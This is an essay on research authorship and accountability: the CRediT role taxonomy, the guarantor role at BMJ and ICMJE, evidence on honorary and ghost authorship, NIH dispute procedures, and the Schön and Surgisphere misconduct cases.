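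Other publishers can adopt the new fields gradually or keep their existing ones. Some who tried early had problems. On 27 July a user complained that the system was rejecting a correctly formatted file, and on 28 September Crossref staff confirmed that CRediT roles were causing errors and that they were still working on a fix. Most contribution data will probably take some time to reach the people who want to use it.

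### Why the committee has left the roles alone

Research has changed since 2015, especially with the growth of data-intensive work and AI, and several studies have proposed new roles or different definitions. Hosseini and colleagues accept that CRediT needs updating but give three reasons for not doing it yet. The proposals differ so much between disciplines that no single list is likely to satisfy everyone. A longer list, or one that changed often, would be harder to use and to apply across fields. And the committee lacks the resources to coordinate a revision.

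The lack of resources may be the deciding reason. Allen and Veronique Kiermer, two of that paper's five authors, also helped write a 2025 comment in Nature calling for the types of contribution to be updated and extended. *The Contributor Role Taxonomy tool must serve to record extent of authorship* (2026), a letter responding to the comment, argues that CRediT should record how much each person did as well as what kind of work it was. The optional degrees already do this crudely. More precise degrees would make credit fairer, but a critic still couldn't learn from them which author has to reply.

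Critics can therefore object that CRediT is a laborious way to assign credit, especially in very large teams. For the Higgs paper, with 5,154 authors and 14 roles, somebody would have to make 72,156 yes-or-no decisions, and every author would then need a chance to check them. *Is authorship sufficient for today's collaborative research?* (Vasilevsky, Hosseini and colleagues, 2020) points out that people also come and go during a long project and their tasks change. The team would therefore have to keep the record up to date for years. Hosseini and colleagues themselves list the fair assignment of roles among hundreds of authors as an unsolved problem.

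CRediT's defenders can reply that it was meant to supplement authorship rules. NISO's *How to implement CRediT* says it "can complement and enhance authorship". On this view, the authorship rules oblige authors to answer for the work, and CRediT helps people find who did the relevant part. In the blood-pressure trial, a critic would use the roles to find the two analysts, and the ICMJE's accountability criterion would oblige the other authors to act if neither replied.

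The two measures work well together in a medical journal that enforces both. But this reply doesn't address the drawback, and it fails for a document with no authorship rules. A report by a panel of experts may well be such a document, and a list of roles in it would credit the members for their work without committing any of them to answer questions about it.

### Activities and claims

CRediT sorts work by type of activity, but critics usually object to a particular claim. The claim that the blood-pressure drug saves money depends on D.F.'s data, H.K.'s estimate of how many strokes the drug prevents and M.S.'s figures for what a stroke costs. The claim that the drug prevents strokes depends on D.F.'s and H.K.'s work but not on M.S.'s. Activities and claims don't match one to one, so a reader can't tell from the roles alone who can answer for which claim.

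CRediT roles don't record which finding each contributor worked on. This seldom matters in a paper with one main result, because whoever is credited with formal analysis probably did the analysis behind that result. It matters much more in a report with several separate findings. Suppose a group of experts concludes that releasing an AI model would make a biological attack more likely. The person who tested the model's laboratory advice and the person who bypassed its safeguards would both be listed under "Investigation", although neither could defend the other's finding.

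The virologist, who judges that a certain procedure is where most amateurs fail, is harder to classify. She has run no experiment and applied no formal technique to data. Conceptualization and validation are perhaps the nearest roles, but neither describes an expert judgement on which the conclusion depends. Synthesis has no role of its own either. Formal analysis includes synthesizing data with formal techniques, but not joining three findings by argument, and the person who did that would probably be credited only with writing the first draft.

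Vasilevsky and colleagues propose a more detailed record, the Contributor Attribution Model, which links each person through a role to a research object, such as a dataset or a piece of software. It could link H.K. to the stroke analysis and M.S. to the cost analysis, restoring what the conversion to CRediT lost. A panel could adapt the idea by treating each finding as an object and listing who worked on it. Even then, the record would show only that M.S. had calculated the savings, though M.S. might have used assumptions that T.W. insisted on and might not believe the answer.

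## What does a guarantor promise?

A guarantor commits to defending the whole paper's conclusions, which a contribution statement doesn't commit anyone to do. Editors have disagreed since the 1990s about how much this commitment involves.

Guarantors came into medical publishing as part of a plan to abolish authorship. At a conference in Nottingham in 1996, Drummond Rennie, a deputy editor of JAMA, argued that journals should instead list contributors and describe what each had done. He suggested that in a complex study the contributors could also name guarantors, who would act for the group in approving an editor's revisions. Rennie, Yank and Emanuel gave guarantors more responsibility in the full proposal, published in 1997. In the definition quoted by *Authorship is dying* (Smith, 1997), guarantors have contributed substantially and have also taken extra steps to make sure that the whole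 project is sound. They "organise, oversee, and double check", and they accept accountability for every part of the manuscript, before and after publication.

Richard Smith, then editor of the BMJ, supported most of the plan. Contributors would be fully responsible for their own contributions, and at least one guarantor would be accountable for the whole, because in too many cases of fraud nobody had accepted responsibility. But he doubted that a guarantor could double-check every aspect of a study that included molecular biology, statistics and economics. He also wondered whether the guarantor needed to have contributed much. Perhaps it could sometimes be the person who had hired the researchers, which would make the role resemble ministerial responsibility.

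### Checking and answering

Smith's guarantor promises only to answer for the work, whereas Rennie's also promises to have checked it. Smith's guarantor is like a British government minister, who answers to Parliament for what a department does, including the mistakes of officials the minister has never met. Nobody assumes that the minister checked those officials' work.

| | "I have checked it" | "I will answer for it" |
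|---|---|---|
| Access | The data, code and records, before publication | The same material, or people who will produce it, for as long as questions may arise |
| Competence | Enough to find errors in every specialty | Enough to understand a complaint, choose an expert and recognise an evasive reply |
| Authority | Enough to get the files from colleagues | Enough to make colleagues respond, order a new analysis, and correct or withdraw the paper |

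Suppose T.W., who designed and supervised the blood-pressure trial, becomes its guarantor but knows no health economics. For M.S.'s cost analysis, "I have checked it" can then mean little more than that T.W. read it and found it plausible. T.W. can honestly say "I will answer for it", but this at most gives T.W. a reason to be careful, and it gives readers no new evidence that the drug saves money. Readers would be most reassured by a guarantor's promise to have checked every part of a composite conclusion, but no single person can keep that promise.

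Teams can narrow the gap by making the guarantor responsible for ensuring that someone competent has checked the work. Smith suggested that guarantors might satisfy themselves that their colleagues' departments had high standards of ethics and supervision. Washington University in St. Louis's *Research Integrity & Authorship* addresses the data more directly. It makes the lead author responsible for the integrity of the whole work, including ensuring that "reasonable care and effort" has gone into determining that the data are complete, accurate and reasonably interpreted. T.W. could do this by asking a second health economist to go through M.S.'s spreadsheet.

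The comparison with ministers is weakest on authority. A minister can order officials to hand over their files, and the head of a laboratory can do much the same with employees. But if M.S. works at another university, T.W. can only request the files.

Letting the boss be guarantor has another drawback. In *Changing authorship system might be counterproductive*, a reader's letter that the BMJ printed with Smith's editorial, Scott (1997) argued that authorship reflects the power relations in science and that a new system would only obscure them further. In another of the letters, Ezsias, a hospital doctor in Oxford, described how consultants became co-authors because junior doctors needed their consent to use patients' data. Under Smith's suggestion, such a consultant might become the guarantor instead. That would at least be more honest, because the consultant wouldn't be claiming to have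 done the research and would have accepted a duty in return for being named.

### The BMJ's rule

BMJ, which publishes The BMJ and other journals, now requires every article to include a contributorship statement that identifies the guarantor. BMJ's *Authorship and contributorship*, last updated in March 2023, sets three conditions for the role.

The guarantor must take "full responsibility" for the finished work "and/or the conduct of the study". The finished work is the paper, and the conduct of the study includes how the team treated patients and collected data. If D.F.'s staff had enrolled patients in the blood-pressure trial without proper consent, every number in the paper might still be right. Because of the "and/or", a reader who sees only T.W.'s name can't tell whether T.W. has accepted responsibility for the consent forms. BMJ may have wanted wording that also suits articles that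 don't report a study, but for a trial a plain "and" would be better.

The guarantor must also have "had access to the data", so no one can guarantee a paper if its sponsor withheld the data from them. But a guarantor can meet this requirement without checking or even opening the files. The access also doesn't have to last, so a guarantor who changes jobs may have lost it by the time a complaint arrives.

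Finally, the guarantor must have "controlled the decision to publish". Without this condition, a researcher could have to answer for a paper that a drug company had rushed out or altered. But BMJ also applies the ICMJE criteria, which require every author to approve the final version, so a guarantor cannot publish over a co-author's objection. Control presumably means the guarantor could have stopped publication and no outsider could have overruled the team. The condition covers only the original decision and gives the guarantor no control over a later correction or retraction, which is when a critic would most want the guarantor to have it.

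The rule doesn't mention double-checking or expertise, so it is much closer to Smith's idea of a guarantor than to Rennie's. But Smith's head of department who had contributed little would probably not qualify. BMJ doesn't allow an author who died before publication to be the guarantor and asks the team to reassign the role among the living authors, which implies that guarantors are authors and must meet all four criteria.

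If the guarantor dies after publication, BMJ typically leaves the name as it is. The other authors can post an online response saying whom to contact, but nobody takes over the guarantor's promise. Even a living guarantor may not hear about a problem, because BMJ sends notice of readers' responses to the corresponding author and its policy doesn't provide for copying in the guarantor. If R.B. were the corresponding author of the blood-pressure paper, T.W. might learn of a serious criticism only if R.B. passed it on.

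### Several guarantors

Many guarantor models allow more than one guarantor. Rennie and his colleagues wrote of guarantors in the plural, and Smith asked for at least one. *Scientific misconduct and accountability in teams* (Hussinger and Pellens, 2019), however, describes guarantor models as making a single author accountable.

Crammer, a retired psychiatrist who also wrote to the BMJ in 1997, wanted to limit the byline to four people who would "take responsibility for everything said and done", which would in effect make every author a guarantor. They would have to be satisfied that their specialist colleagues' data were valid, and a separate section would list those colleagues and their contributions.

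Four guarantors can cover more specialties than one, and if one dies or stops replying, three are left. But each may wait for another to act. A team could reduce this risk by agreeing in advance who deals with a complaint first, though that is nearly the same as having a single guarantor with three deputies.

Teams can also divide the guarantee. *Why do we need international standards on responsible research publication*, which reproduces a set of standards for editors, says that each part of a paper should have at least one author who takes responsibility for its validity, and that readers should be able to see who that is. When several laboratories work together, the obvious candidate is a senior scientist from each. That person knows the methods, can open the notebooks and supervises the people who kept them, so may well be able to say truthfully that they have checked the work.

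But errors can also arise when one author uses another's results. In the blood-pressure trial, H.K. estimates how many strokes the drug prevents, and M.S. uses the estimate to calculate savings. Suppose H.K.'s figure covers five years and M.S. takes it for an annual one. The yearly savings would be five times too high, even though H.K.'s analysis is correct and M.S. has the right cost per stroke. Each could vouch for their own work in good faith. The standards also expect all authors to be familiar with the whole paper, which might reveal the error, but being familiar with a paper isn't the same as being responsible for how its parts fit together.

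When a paper combines work from several groups, the most sensible arrangement is probably for a senior person from each group to check and vouch for that group's part. One guarantor would check the synthesis step and answer for the whole paper.

A meeting can help. McQuay and Moore reported in 1997 that their pain relief unit in Oxford read through the final version of each paper aloud or otherwise in "public", with everyone involved present. At such a meeting, H.K. might have noticed that M.S. was describing the five-year figure as an annual one.

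### What became of the reform

Smith thought the move from authors to contributors and guarantors would begin "a new era". The BMJ offered the new system to researchers who wanted it and kept ordinary lists of authors for the rest. The Lancet had already started to print contributors' roles, but it didn't adopt guarantors. Contribution statements spread, but they didn't replace the byline as intended. The BMJ now prints the authors' names at the top of a paper and the contributorship statement, including the guarantor, at the end.

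The ICMJE took up part of the idea and later dropped it. According to Huth and Case in *The URM*, a history of the committee's guidelines, some editors in the mid-1990s wanted less strict authorship criteria because not every author could take public responsibility for a whole manuscript. Others wanted a guarantor. By 2000 the committee had accepted both points. Authors would answer for "appropriate portions" of the work, and one or more of them should take responsibility for the whole.

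The ICMJE's *Uniform Requirements for Manuscripts Submitted to Biomedical Journals* (2004) used weaker wording. The committee reported that "some journals" asked for guarantors, who took responsibility for the work "from inception to published article". It strongly encouraged editors to have a policy on identifying who was responsible for the integrity of the whole work, but left the details to them. Huth and Case thought that a 2003 rewrite had returned the authorship criteria to their earlier, stricter form. The change to authors' responsibility seems to have been smaller than they suggest, since the October 2004 text still held each author responsible only for appropriate portions of the work.

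In 2013 the ICMJE made every author accountable for the whole work. Its *Recommendations for the Conduct, Reporting, Editing, and Publication of Scholarly Work* (2014), dated December of that year, no longer contained the word "guarantor" but still encouraged editors to adopt a policy identifying who was responsible for the whole. The 2015 *Recommendations*, announced that December (ICMJE, 2015), omitted that advice and encouraged only a contributorship policy. The advice is also absent from the 2017 *Recommendations* and the current text.

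The announcement doesn't explain the deletion. The committee may have considered the advice redundant once every author was accountable, or worried that naming one guarantor would give the others an excuse to avoid responsibility.

A narrower guarantee survived. In both 2004 and 2017, the ICMJE allowed editors to ask authors for a signed statement when a study's funder had a financial interest in the result. The signatory declares "full access to all of the data" and takes complete responsibility for the data's integrity and the accuracy of the analysis. Some journals require this of at least one author of any original research, and the Council of Science Editors' *Editor Roles and Responsibilities* notes that people sometimes call this a guarantor policy. The statement covers the points where commercial pressure is most worrying, but not the conclusions, so an author could sign it for a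 paper that draws an unjustified recommendation from accurate numbers.

### A letter with three guarantors

Once a journal makes guarantors compulsory, authors may name them simply to complete the form. *Commentary on ‘inimical effects of COVID-19 on surgical residency’* (Jaumdally, Salih and Al-Jabir, 2020), published in a surgical journal in October 2020, is a letter of a few paragraphs about medical students and junior doctors who had missed placements during the pandemic. A disclosure form is printed beneath it, with the instructions to authors left in. The form defines the guarantor in almost the same words as BMJ, as "one or more people" who accept full responsibility, had access to the data and controlled the decision to publish. It adds that "providing a guarantor is compulsory", and all three authors listed themselves.

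The letter's three guarantors had done nothing wrong. They all had the same roles, conceptualisation and writing, and each could easily have checked the whole letter. But there were no data for them to access, as they stated on the form, and the list of guarantors merely repeats the byline, so readers can't learn from it who would reply to a complaint. We can't tell from one letter how often this happens, but any journal that uses the same form for a commentary and a clinical trial can expect some answers like this one.

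### What a guarantor adds

In the 1997 plan, a guarantor had a clear purpose because the other contributors would have answered only for their own parts. The ICMJE's current criteria already require every author to help resolve questions about any part of the paper, which raises the question of what more a guarantor would do.

Some critics think nobody should be a guarantor. *Responsibility for scientific misconduct in collaborative papers* argues that it is unreasonable to hold either every author or one particular author morally responsible for all of a fraudulent paper. It proposes that guidelines instead specify which duties go with which role. This is persuasive about blame. If M.S. invented the hospital costs and T.W. had no reason for suspicion, T.W. is not to blame. But T.W. could still owe readers an explanation and a correction, because answerability doesn't depend on fault. A guarantor's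 duty to respond is also the sort of duty that can go with a role. The problem is phrases such as "full responsibility", which blur the difference between blame and answerability and may scare off careful people.

The best argument for a guarantor is that when people share a duty, someone has to act first. If a reader questions the savings in the blood-pressure paper, all five authors must make sure the question is answered, but each can reasonably assume that another has started. A guarantor can't assume that, and the reader has a named person to write to again if the first reply is poor. The editor also knows whom to hold responsible if no reply comes.

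Choosing a guarantor may help even more before publication. T.W. would have to find out whether the sponsor will open its database and whether M.S. will keep the spreadsheets. If T.W. then declined the role because the sponsor had refused, the other authors would learn of the problem while they could still do something about it. A general promise of accountability, which all five can make by ticking a box, is less likely to prompt such questions. Under BMJ's conditions, readers also know that a particular person had access to the data and control over publication, which the ICMJE's accountability criterion doesn't establish.

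Having a guarantor works only if the other authors remain accountable too. Otherwise, they could tell a critic to ask the guarantor. BMJ avoids this problem by applying the ICMJE's criteria to every author and adding a guarantor. Kiermer and colleagues want at least one team member to be responsible for the whole work, which in effect revives the guarantor without the name. But they would ask less of the other authors than the ICMJE does, so more would depend on that person.

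Being a guarantor also brings little reward. In *Authorship Matrix*, Clement (2013) proposed dividing the effort behind a paper into ideas, work, writing and "stewardship", which includes finding resources, leading the project and being the guarantor of the entire work. In an example based on a study of oil-spill waste from Alabama beaches, a team of five gave stewardship 15%, the lowest share of the four. Clement thought it should always come last because its contribution is indirect. A conscientious guarantor would spend time on other people's data before publication and might answer letters about the paper for years afterwards. Under this scheme, all of that would share the 15% with raising the money and managing the team.

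## Are contribution statements accurate, and do they change behaviour?

Journals rely on authors to describe their own contributions. An editor who reads that D.F. collected the data in the blood-pressure trial usually has only the team's word for it. Researchers who study the accuracy of these statements also rarely see the notebooks, drafts and emails that would show who did what. Most have looked for indirect signs of error, such as answers that change when the form changes or when the same person fills it in again.

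Many of these studies count honorary authors, whom they define broadly as anyone whose reported contributions fall short of the ICMJE's criteria. This includes someone who worked on the project for a year but didn't report helping to write the paper. The older studies apply only the criteria for contribution, writing and approval, because the ICMJE didn't add accountability until 2013.

### How the form affects the answers

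In 2002, the BMJ asked authors to describe their contributions in their own words, Annals of Internal Medicine asked them to choose from a list, and JAMA used a checklist with instructions on which contributions qualified someone as an author. *Authorship Criteria and Disclosure of Contributions* (2004) compared 260 research articles from these three medical journals. It counted 121 honorary authors out of 562 in Annals and 46 out of 482 in the BMJ, but only 3 out of 641 in JAMA. Most of the honorary authors had reported no part in writing or revising the article.

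JAMA's authors may really have been more deserving of authorship. The three journals publish different kinds of research by different teams, and their editors may not have been equally strict about bylines. A comparison of published articles can't separate these explanations from the effect of the form.

*In the Eye of the Beholder*, a conference abstract, describes a randomized trial at the Croatian Medical Journal. The journal sent one of three forms to 1,462 authors on 332 submitted manuscripts. One form was open-ended, another offered 11 contributions to choose from, and the third told authors how many contributions they needed to meet each of the ICMJE's criteria.

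| Form | Honorary authors, three journals in 2002 | Honorary authors, randomized trial |
|---|---|---|
| Authors' own words | 9.5% (BMJ) | 54.7% |
| List of contributions | 21.5% (Annals) | 62.8% |
| Checklist with instructions | 0.5% (JAMA) | 18.7% |

The percentages in the trial are much higher partly because it also counted people who hadn't reported approving the final version. But the three forms rank in the same order in both columns. Because the trial assigned the forms at random, the three groups should have contained roughly equal shares of undeserving authors, so the form itself seems to have caused the difference between 63% and 19%.

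People might learn from a form's instructions what to tick. Suppose D.F. recruited the patients, collected the data and skimmed a draft of the paper. Asked to describe this contribution, D.F. would probably mention only the patients and the data. But a form with instructions would show D.F. that authors must also have drafted the article or revised it critically. D.F. could then tick "critical revision", which overstates skimming a draft, or risk losing a place on the byline.

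The instructions may also have reminded people of things they had really done. Few authors describing their work would think to mention approving the final version, and approval was the only thing missing for 40% of the trial's honorary authors. The trial had no independent record of the work, so it can't show how much of the difference came from reminders and how much from exaggeration. *Author contributions to ecological publications* discusses the trial and suggests that such checklists push authors towards the answers editors require. It acknowledges that its own survey of ecologists, which used a form like the trial's list of 11 contributions, may have been biased too.

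In either case, a journal could greatly reduce its apparent number of honorary authors by redesigning its form, without removing anybody from a byline.

### Asking the same people twice

The Croatian researchers also tested whether authors gave consistent answers. For each of 201 submitted articles, the corresponding author filled in the list of 11 contributions for the whole team. Four to six weeks later, every author, including the corresponding author, individually completed a blank copy of the same form.

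In 140 of the 201 cases, the corresponding author changed at least one answer about their own work. According to the corresponding authors, 28% of the other 718 authors met all three ICMJE criteria, compared with 40% according to those authors themselves.

Neither account is obviously right. A corresponding author may not know everything a colleague did, and the colleague has a reason to claim more, especially as the journal withheld its decision on the manuscript until all the forms were back. But people didn't always claim more for themselves. Of the 312 who qualified as authors on the first form, 48 did not qualify on the one they completed themselves.

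When they filled in the form a second time, only 8 of the 201 corresponding authors changed their answer about whether they had helped conceive and design the study, but about 21% changed their answer about whether they would guarantee the integrity of the entire study. The guarantee question asks what an author is willing to do, not what the author did months ago, so forgetfulness is a poor explanation for the changes. Perhaps some people ticked the box without much thought. A critic can't rely much on a guarantor whose answer changes from one form to the next, which is a reason to ask for this commitment separately and explain what it involves.

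These studies are more than twenty years old and used lists that predate CRediT. CRediT's published definitions may prevent some misunderstandings, but they don't remove the incentive to claim more. Hosseini and colleagues say that editors still need to prepare for possible misuse of the roles.

### How common are honorary and ghost authors?

Estimates of honorary authorship depend heavily on how a survey asks about it. *Honorary authorship is highly prevalent in health sciences* pooled 15 surveys in which 5,111 researchers reported what their co-authors had contributed to a particular paper. The surveyors compared the answers with the ICMJE criteria, and the pooled rate of honorary authorship was 51%. *Beyond genuine collaboration* reports a pooled rate of 18% when surveys instead explained the criteria and relied on respondents' own judgement.

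Some respondents may have been reluctant to call a colleague undeserving, but many may have thought the colleague had earned a place on the byline without meeting all the criteria. The 51% is also an average of surveys whose results differed much more than chance would explain, so it is a poor guide to any particular field.

The measured rate of honorary authorship depends heavily on how it is defined. *And the credit goes to …*, a survey of social scientists, applied the ICMJE criteria to about 1,880 papers and found at least one honorary author on 816 of them (43%). But it could identify only 134 authors across all the papers who had contributed nothing. Most of the other honorary authors had done something, and few journals in their disciplines follow the ICMJE. Ghost authors were much rarer. At least one was left off 64 papers (3.4%), though 34 of these people had contributed to every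 task in the project.

The best comparison over time comes from medicine. *Honorary and ghost authorship in high impact biomedical journals* (Wislar, Flanagin and colleagues, 2011) surveyed corresponding authors for 896 articles that six leading journals published in 2008, and 630 replied. It compared their answers with those from a survey of articles published in 1996.

| | 1996 | 2008 |
|---|---|---|
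| Articles with an honorary author | 19.3% | 17.6% |
| Articles with a ghost author | 11.5% | 7.9% |
| Articles with either or both | 29.2% | 21.0% |

The small fall in honorary authorship could easily be due to chance, but the fall in ghost authorship probably wasn't. In 2008, original research had higher rates than average of both, with honorary authors on 25% of papers and ghost authors on 12%. All these figures rely on corresponding authors to report breaches of the rules on their own papers, so the true rates may well be higher.

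*Awareness, usage and perceptions of authorship guidelines* (Schroter, Montagni and colleagues, 2020) reports a much larger number. It surveyed people who had submitted research to 18 BMJ journals in 2014 and received 3,859 replies, a response rate of 31%. Of the respondents, 74% had at some time been involved in a study that listed an author who hadn't contributed substantially, and 34% in one that left out somebody who had. These figures cover whole careers, so they are a poor guide to the share of papers affected. A researcher with fifty papers would be among the 74% if only one of them had an honorary co-author. Unless people who had encountered honorary authorship were much more likely to reply, the survey shows that most researchers have encountered it.

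### What readers can learn

Even an imperfect statement may be better than guessing from the order of the names. Bhandari and colleagues showed imaginary bylines of five authors to heads of surgery and medicine departments in the United States and Canada, whose judgement affects careers. According to their summary in the Peer Review Congress' *2009 Abstracts* (2009), 165 replied, and fewer than 40% of them attributed any particular role to the second, third or fourth author. When the last author was the corresponding author, the odds that they credited the first author with designing the study or analysing the data fell by about three-quarters, even though the byline gave no information about who had done either.

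Perneger (2017) and five co-authors examined the contribution statements in the 119 research articles and reviews that Annals of Internal Medicine published in 2015. Each of the 1,139 authors had reported up to ten contributions from the journal's list. First authors reported 7.1 on average, last authors 6.4, and those in the middle 4.0. Almost all first authors (98%) had helped draft the article, and 53% of last authors had obtained funding, a larger share than in any other position. The usual assumptions about first and last authors are therefore roughly right, but the statements add a good deal of information about the other authors.

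Contribution statements are less helpful to someone with a question about a particular number. Half the papers credited at least six people with analysing and interpreting the data, and a reader wouldn't know which of them to ask. The item for statistical expertise typically narrows the choice to two people. At least one paper credited nobody with analysis or interpretation, though it may have been one of the six narrative reviews in the sample.

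The statements also have gaps. Every author must approve the final version, but 11% didn't report doing so. Perneger and co-authors attribute this to practical problems rather than a real lack of approval. That is plausible, but it means a missing entry isn't reliable evidence that an author didn't do something. The journal's list also has no item for accountability or for being a guarantor, so readers can't learn from it who would answer for the paper.

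Readers don't seem to use contribution statements as a substitute for author order. In a survey of more than 6,000 corresponding authors, published in 2017, respondents found the statements helpful for understanding which skills each person had brought to a study, but they still looked at the order of names to judge who had done most of the work and deserved most of the credit. A list of roles doesn't usually show how much effort each one took.

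CRediT now allows researchers to study both kinds of information on a much larger scale. U-CHASS (2026), a research group in Granada, reports that an agreement with the publisher Elsevier has expanded its dataset to more than 1.5 million contribution records. An analysis by González-Salmón and three co-authors found that the relationship between author order and CRediT roles differs substantially between disciplines, and they conclude that position alone may misrepresent who deserves credit. A university comparing an engineer with a biologist therefore has reason to look at their roles too. But a bigger dataset doesn't make the individual records more accurate. If senior researchers everywhere claim "conceptualization" too readily, the bigger dataset will contain the same bias.

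### Settling disputes at the National Institutes of Health

People check contribution claims more carefully when they disagree about them. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) uses CRediT to help settle authorship disputes among researchers in its own laboratories. Partin and Hosseini (2025) describe the procedure in *Using the contributor role taxonomy (CRediT) as a tool in resolving authorship disputes*.

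The NIH has roughly a dozen new disputes a year. Researchers can first try to settle a dispute informally, normally for up to three months, but any of them can start the formal process at any time. In that process, a neutral factfinder gathers the evidence and a senior official makes a binding decision. If the researchers ignore the decision, the NIH can ask a journal to withdraw, correct or retract the paper. About 75% of reported conflicts end within a few months.

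During the formal process, each person in the dispute receives a spreadsheet with the 14 CRediT roles and their definitions, fills in what every researcher contributed, and can add notes. Partin and Hosseini observe that this may be the first time the disputing researchers have described their work systematically and in the same terms. A junior researcher who has only a feeling of being treated unfairly may find it easier to point to a role that a supervisor has left out.

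A second spreadsheet lists every figure in the paper and records who acquired, analysed and interpreted the data behind it. The factfinder may also ask when the data were collected, since disputes sometimes arise after a researcher has left and others have made major contributions. Unlike the CRediT roles, this record links people to particular results, so in the blood-pressure trial it would show which results H.K. analysed and which M.S. analysed.

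The factfinder can compare these answers with laboratory records, drafts and emails, and people on opposite sides have good reason to point out one another's exaggerations. An ordinary contribution statement gets no such scrutiny. The spreadsheets probably give a truer picture because of this scrutiny, not because the 14 roles are especially precise.

CRediT doesn't rank its roles, so a researcher with five hasn't necessarily contributed more than one with two, and someone still has to judge whether the original idea mattered more than a year of experiments. It also doesn't reliably identify the person responsible for the integrity of the whole work. Partin and Hosseini think "supervision" comes close, but research groups use that role differently.

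Their account draws on the NIH's experience and has no comparison group. They find CRediT useful and believe it encourages research groups to document contributions in future. They also expect it to make decisions more consistent, but present this as a hypothesis for others to test with anonymized records of disputes.

### Do statements deter honorary authorship?

Supporters of contribution statements hope that people will be less willing to add an honorary author if they have to state publicly what that person did. The evidence for this is weak. In an early analysis of their survey, also in the Peer Review Congress abstracts, Wislar and three colleagues compared the four journals that published authors' contributions with the two that didn't. They found no significant difference in rates of honorary or ghost authorship.

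That doesn't prove that statements have no effect. There were only six journals, and they differ in many other ways. The researchers also chose their sample size to detect a change of ten percentage points between the two survey years. If publishing contributions had reduced honorary authorship from 20% to 15%, the survey could easily have missed it.

The decline in ghost authorship since 1996 is no better evidence. Journals introduced other policies during those years, and awareness of the problem grew. A contribution statement that covers only the people on the byline also doesn't show whether anyone was left off.

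Annals of Internal Medicine published contributions in both 2002 and 2015, which allows another rough comparison. In 2002, 21.5% of its authors failed the contribution criterion, the writing criterion or both, and the figures for 2015 imply a share between 17% and 24%. The later sample included reviews as well as original research, so the two years aren't strictly comparable, but thirteen years of published statements don't seem to have made much difference.

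One reason may be that the person who fills in the form often has little power over the byline. In a survey of authors who had submitted papers to the Chinese Medical Journal, reported in the same abstracts, 29% of 220 first authors said their manuscript listed an author who didn't qualify, in most cases the head of a department or institution. A junior researcher who can't keep a boss off the byline is unlikely to leave the boss's contributions blank on the form.

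Discussing authorship earlier may help more. In the survey by Schroter and colleagues, 58% of researchers whose institutions frequently encouraged the use of authorship guidelines said that their teams had discussed early on who would be an author, compared with 40% of the rest. Where teams had applied explicit criteria to their latest paper, 93% of respondents thought the choice of authors was fair, compared with 69% where they hadn't. Well-run institutions may be better at all of these things, so the survey can't show that the guidelines caused these differences. Knowing the rules also doesn't seem to be enough, since only 64% of those who said they were very familiar with the ICMJE criteria reported that their latest paper had used explicit criteria.

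There is good evidence that contribution statements give readers information that a byline doesn't, even if some of the details are wrong. There is much less evidence that they help correct errors, because none of these studies followed a complaint to see whether the statement helped a critic find the right author or produced a faster correction. Deterrence would be easier to test. A journal could tell some research teams, before they chose their authors, that it would publish everyone's contributions, and then compare their bylines with those of teams it hadn't told. The Croatian trial couldn't test deterrence this way, because its forms went out after the manuscripts had been submitted with their authors already listed.

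## Who answers when a paper collapses?

A complaint about a published paper can end in a correction, a retraction or a finding of misconduct. It then matters what each author had seen and promised. The co-authors whom Darsee and Slutsky added to their papers had often done no work on them. Responsibility is harder to assign when co-authors did their own share honestly but someone else's share was false.

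### Jan Hendrik Schön

Schön was a physicist at Bell Labs, the research arm of Lucent. Around 2000, he and his colleagues reported that they had made organic materials act as superconductors, lasers and single-molecule transistors. Other laboratories could not reproduce the results. In the spring of 2002, physicists pointed out that figures in different papers looked suspiciously alike, according to Physics Today's *Investigation Finds that One Lucent Physicist Engaged in Scientific Misconduct* (2002). Bell Labs set up a committee to investigate, chaired by Malcolm Beasley of Stanford University, with three members from universities, one from Bell Labs and one from a Lucent spin-off.

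In *Report of the Investigation Committee on the Possibility of Scientific Misconduct*, Beasley, Datta and colleagues (2002) examined 24 allegations about 25 papers and found misconduct in 16 of the allegations. In a paper on a superconducting plastic, two curves were presented as separate measurements, but one was the other multiplied by 3.96, except at one point.

Schön had made nearly all the devices, measured them and processed the data alone. None of his 20 co-authors had witnessed any of the most significant results. The machine that applied a crucial insulating layer was at his old university in Konstanz, Germany, not at Bell Labs. He had deleted almost all the raw data, reportedly because his computer lacked memory, and no working device survived. Even a co-author willing to answer for the results would have had little evidence to show a critic. The committee found the duplicated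 curves only because early electronic drafts of the papers still contained the data plotted in the figures.

The committee cleared all the co-authors of misconduct. It then asked whether they had taken appropriate professional responsibility for the papers, since co-authors "implicitly endorse the validity" of work they put their names to. The members found no accepted standard to apply. They rejected the view that every co-author is responsible for the whole of a joint project, and considered each person's expertise, seniority and part in the work. They concluded that the co-authors had mostly met their responsibilities, but left one case open.

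Bertram Batlogg led Schön's research group. *Co-authors should play greater role in ensuring validity of research* (Farrar, 2002) reported that the committee questioned whether Batlogg "took a sufficiently critical stance" before others raised explicit doubts. Batlogg replied that he had asked Schön probing questions and received satisfactory answers, but he later admitted that he had trusted Schön too much. John Singleton, an Oxford physicist, said that if one of his own junior researchers had produced such novel results, he would have joined him in the laboratory that night.

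Another co-author, Christian Kloc, had less opportunity to check the measurements. He grew very pure crystals and shared them with groups around the world, and he told Physics Today that he couldn't possibly watch each group make its measurements. Kloc relied on Schön because of how they divided the work, whereas Batlogg did so partly by choice, since a group leader can ask to see an experiment repeated before he signs the paper.

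The American Physical Society (APS) soon wrote this difference into its rules, borrowing some of the committee's language. Its *Supplementary Guidelines on Responsibilities of Coauthors and Collaborators* (2002) make co-authors responsible for an entire paper if, for example, they answer for its critical data or provide scientific leadership for junior colleagues. A co-author who makes a specific, limited contribution is responsible for it but may have only limited responsibility for the other results. By this standard, Batlogg would have had to answer for the papers as a whole and Kloc mainly for his crystals. Under the guidelines, every collaboration should also have a process for checking its results, and every co-author should know what it is.

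### Surgisphere

On 22 May 2020, The Lancet published a study of chloroquine and hydroxychloroquine, two malaria drugs that doctors were giving to Covid-19 patients. It reported on 96,032 patients in 671 hospitals and found that those who took the drugs were more likely to die in hospital. The World Health Organization paused recruitment to the hydroxychloroquine arm of a large trial, as CIDRAP's *Authors retract controversial hydroxychloroquine study* recounts. The data came from Surgisphere, a company whose founder, Sapan Desai, was one of the four authors. The others were Mandeep Mehra, Frank Ruschitzka and Amit Patel, who worked at hospitals or universities in Boston, Zurich and Utah.

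The paper stated that Mehra, who was the corresponding author, and Patel had full access to all the data and final responsibility for the decision to submit. That comes close to what BMJ asks of a guarantor, so readers had reason to think two academics were vouching for the company's figures.

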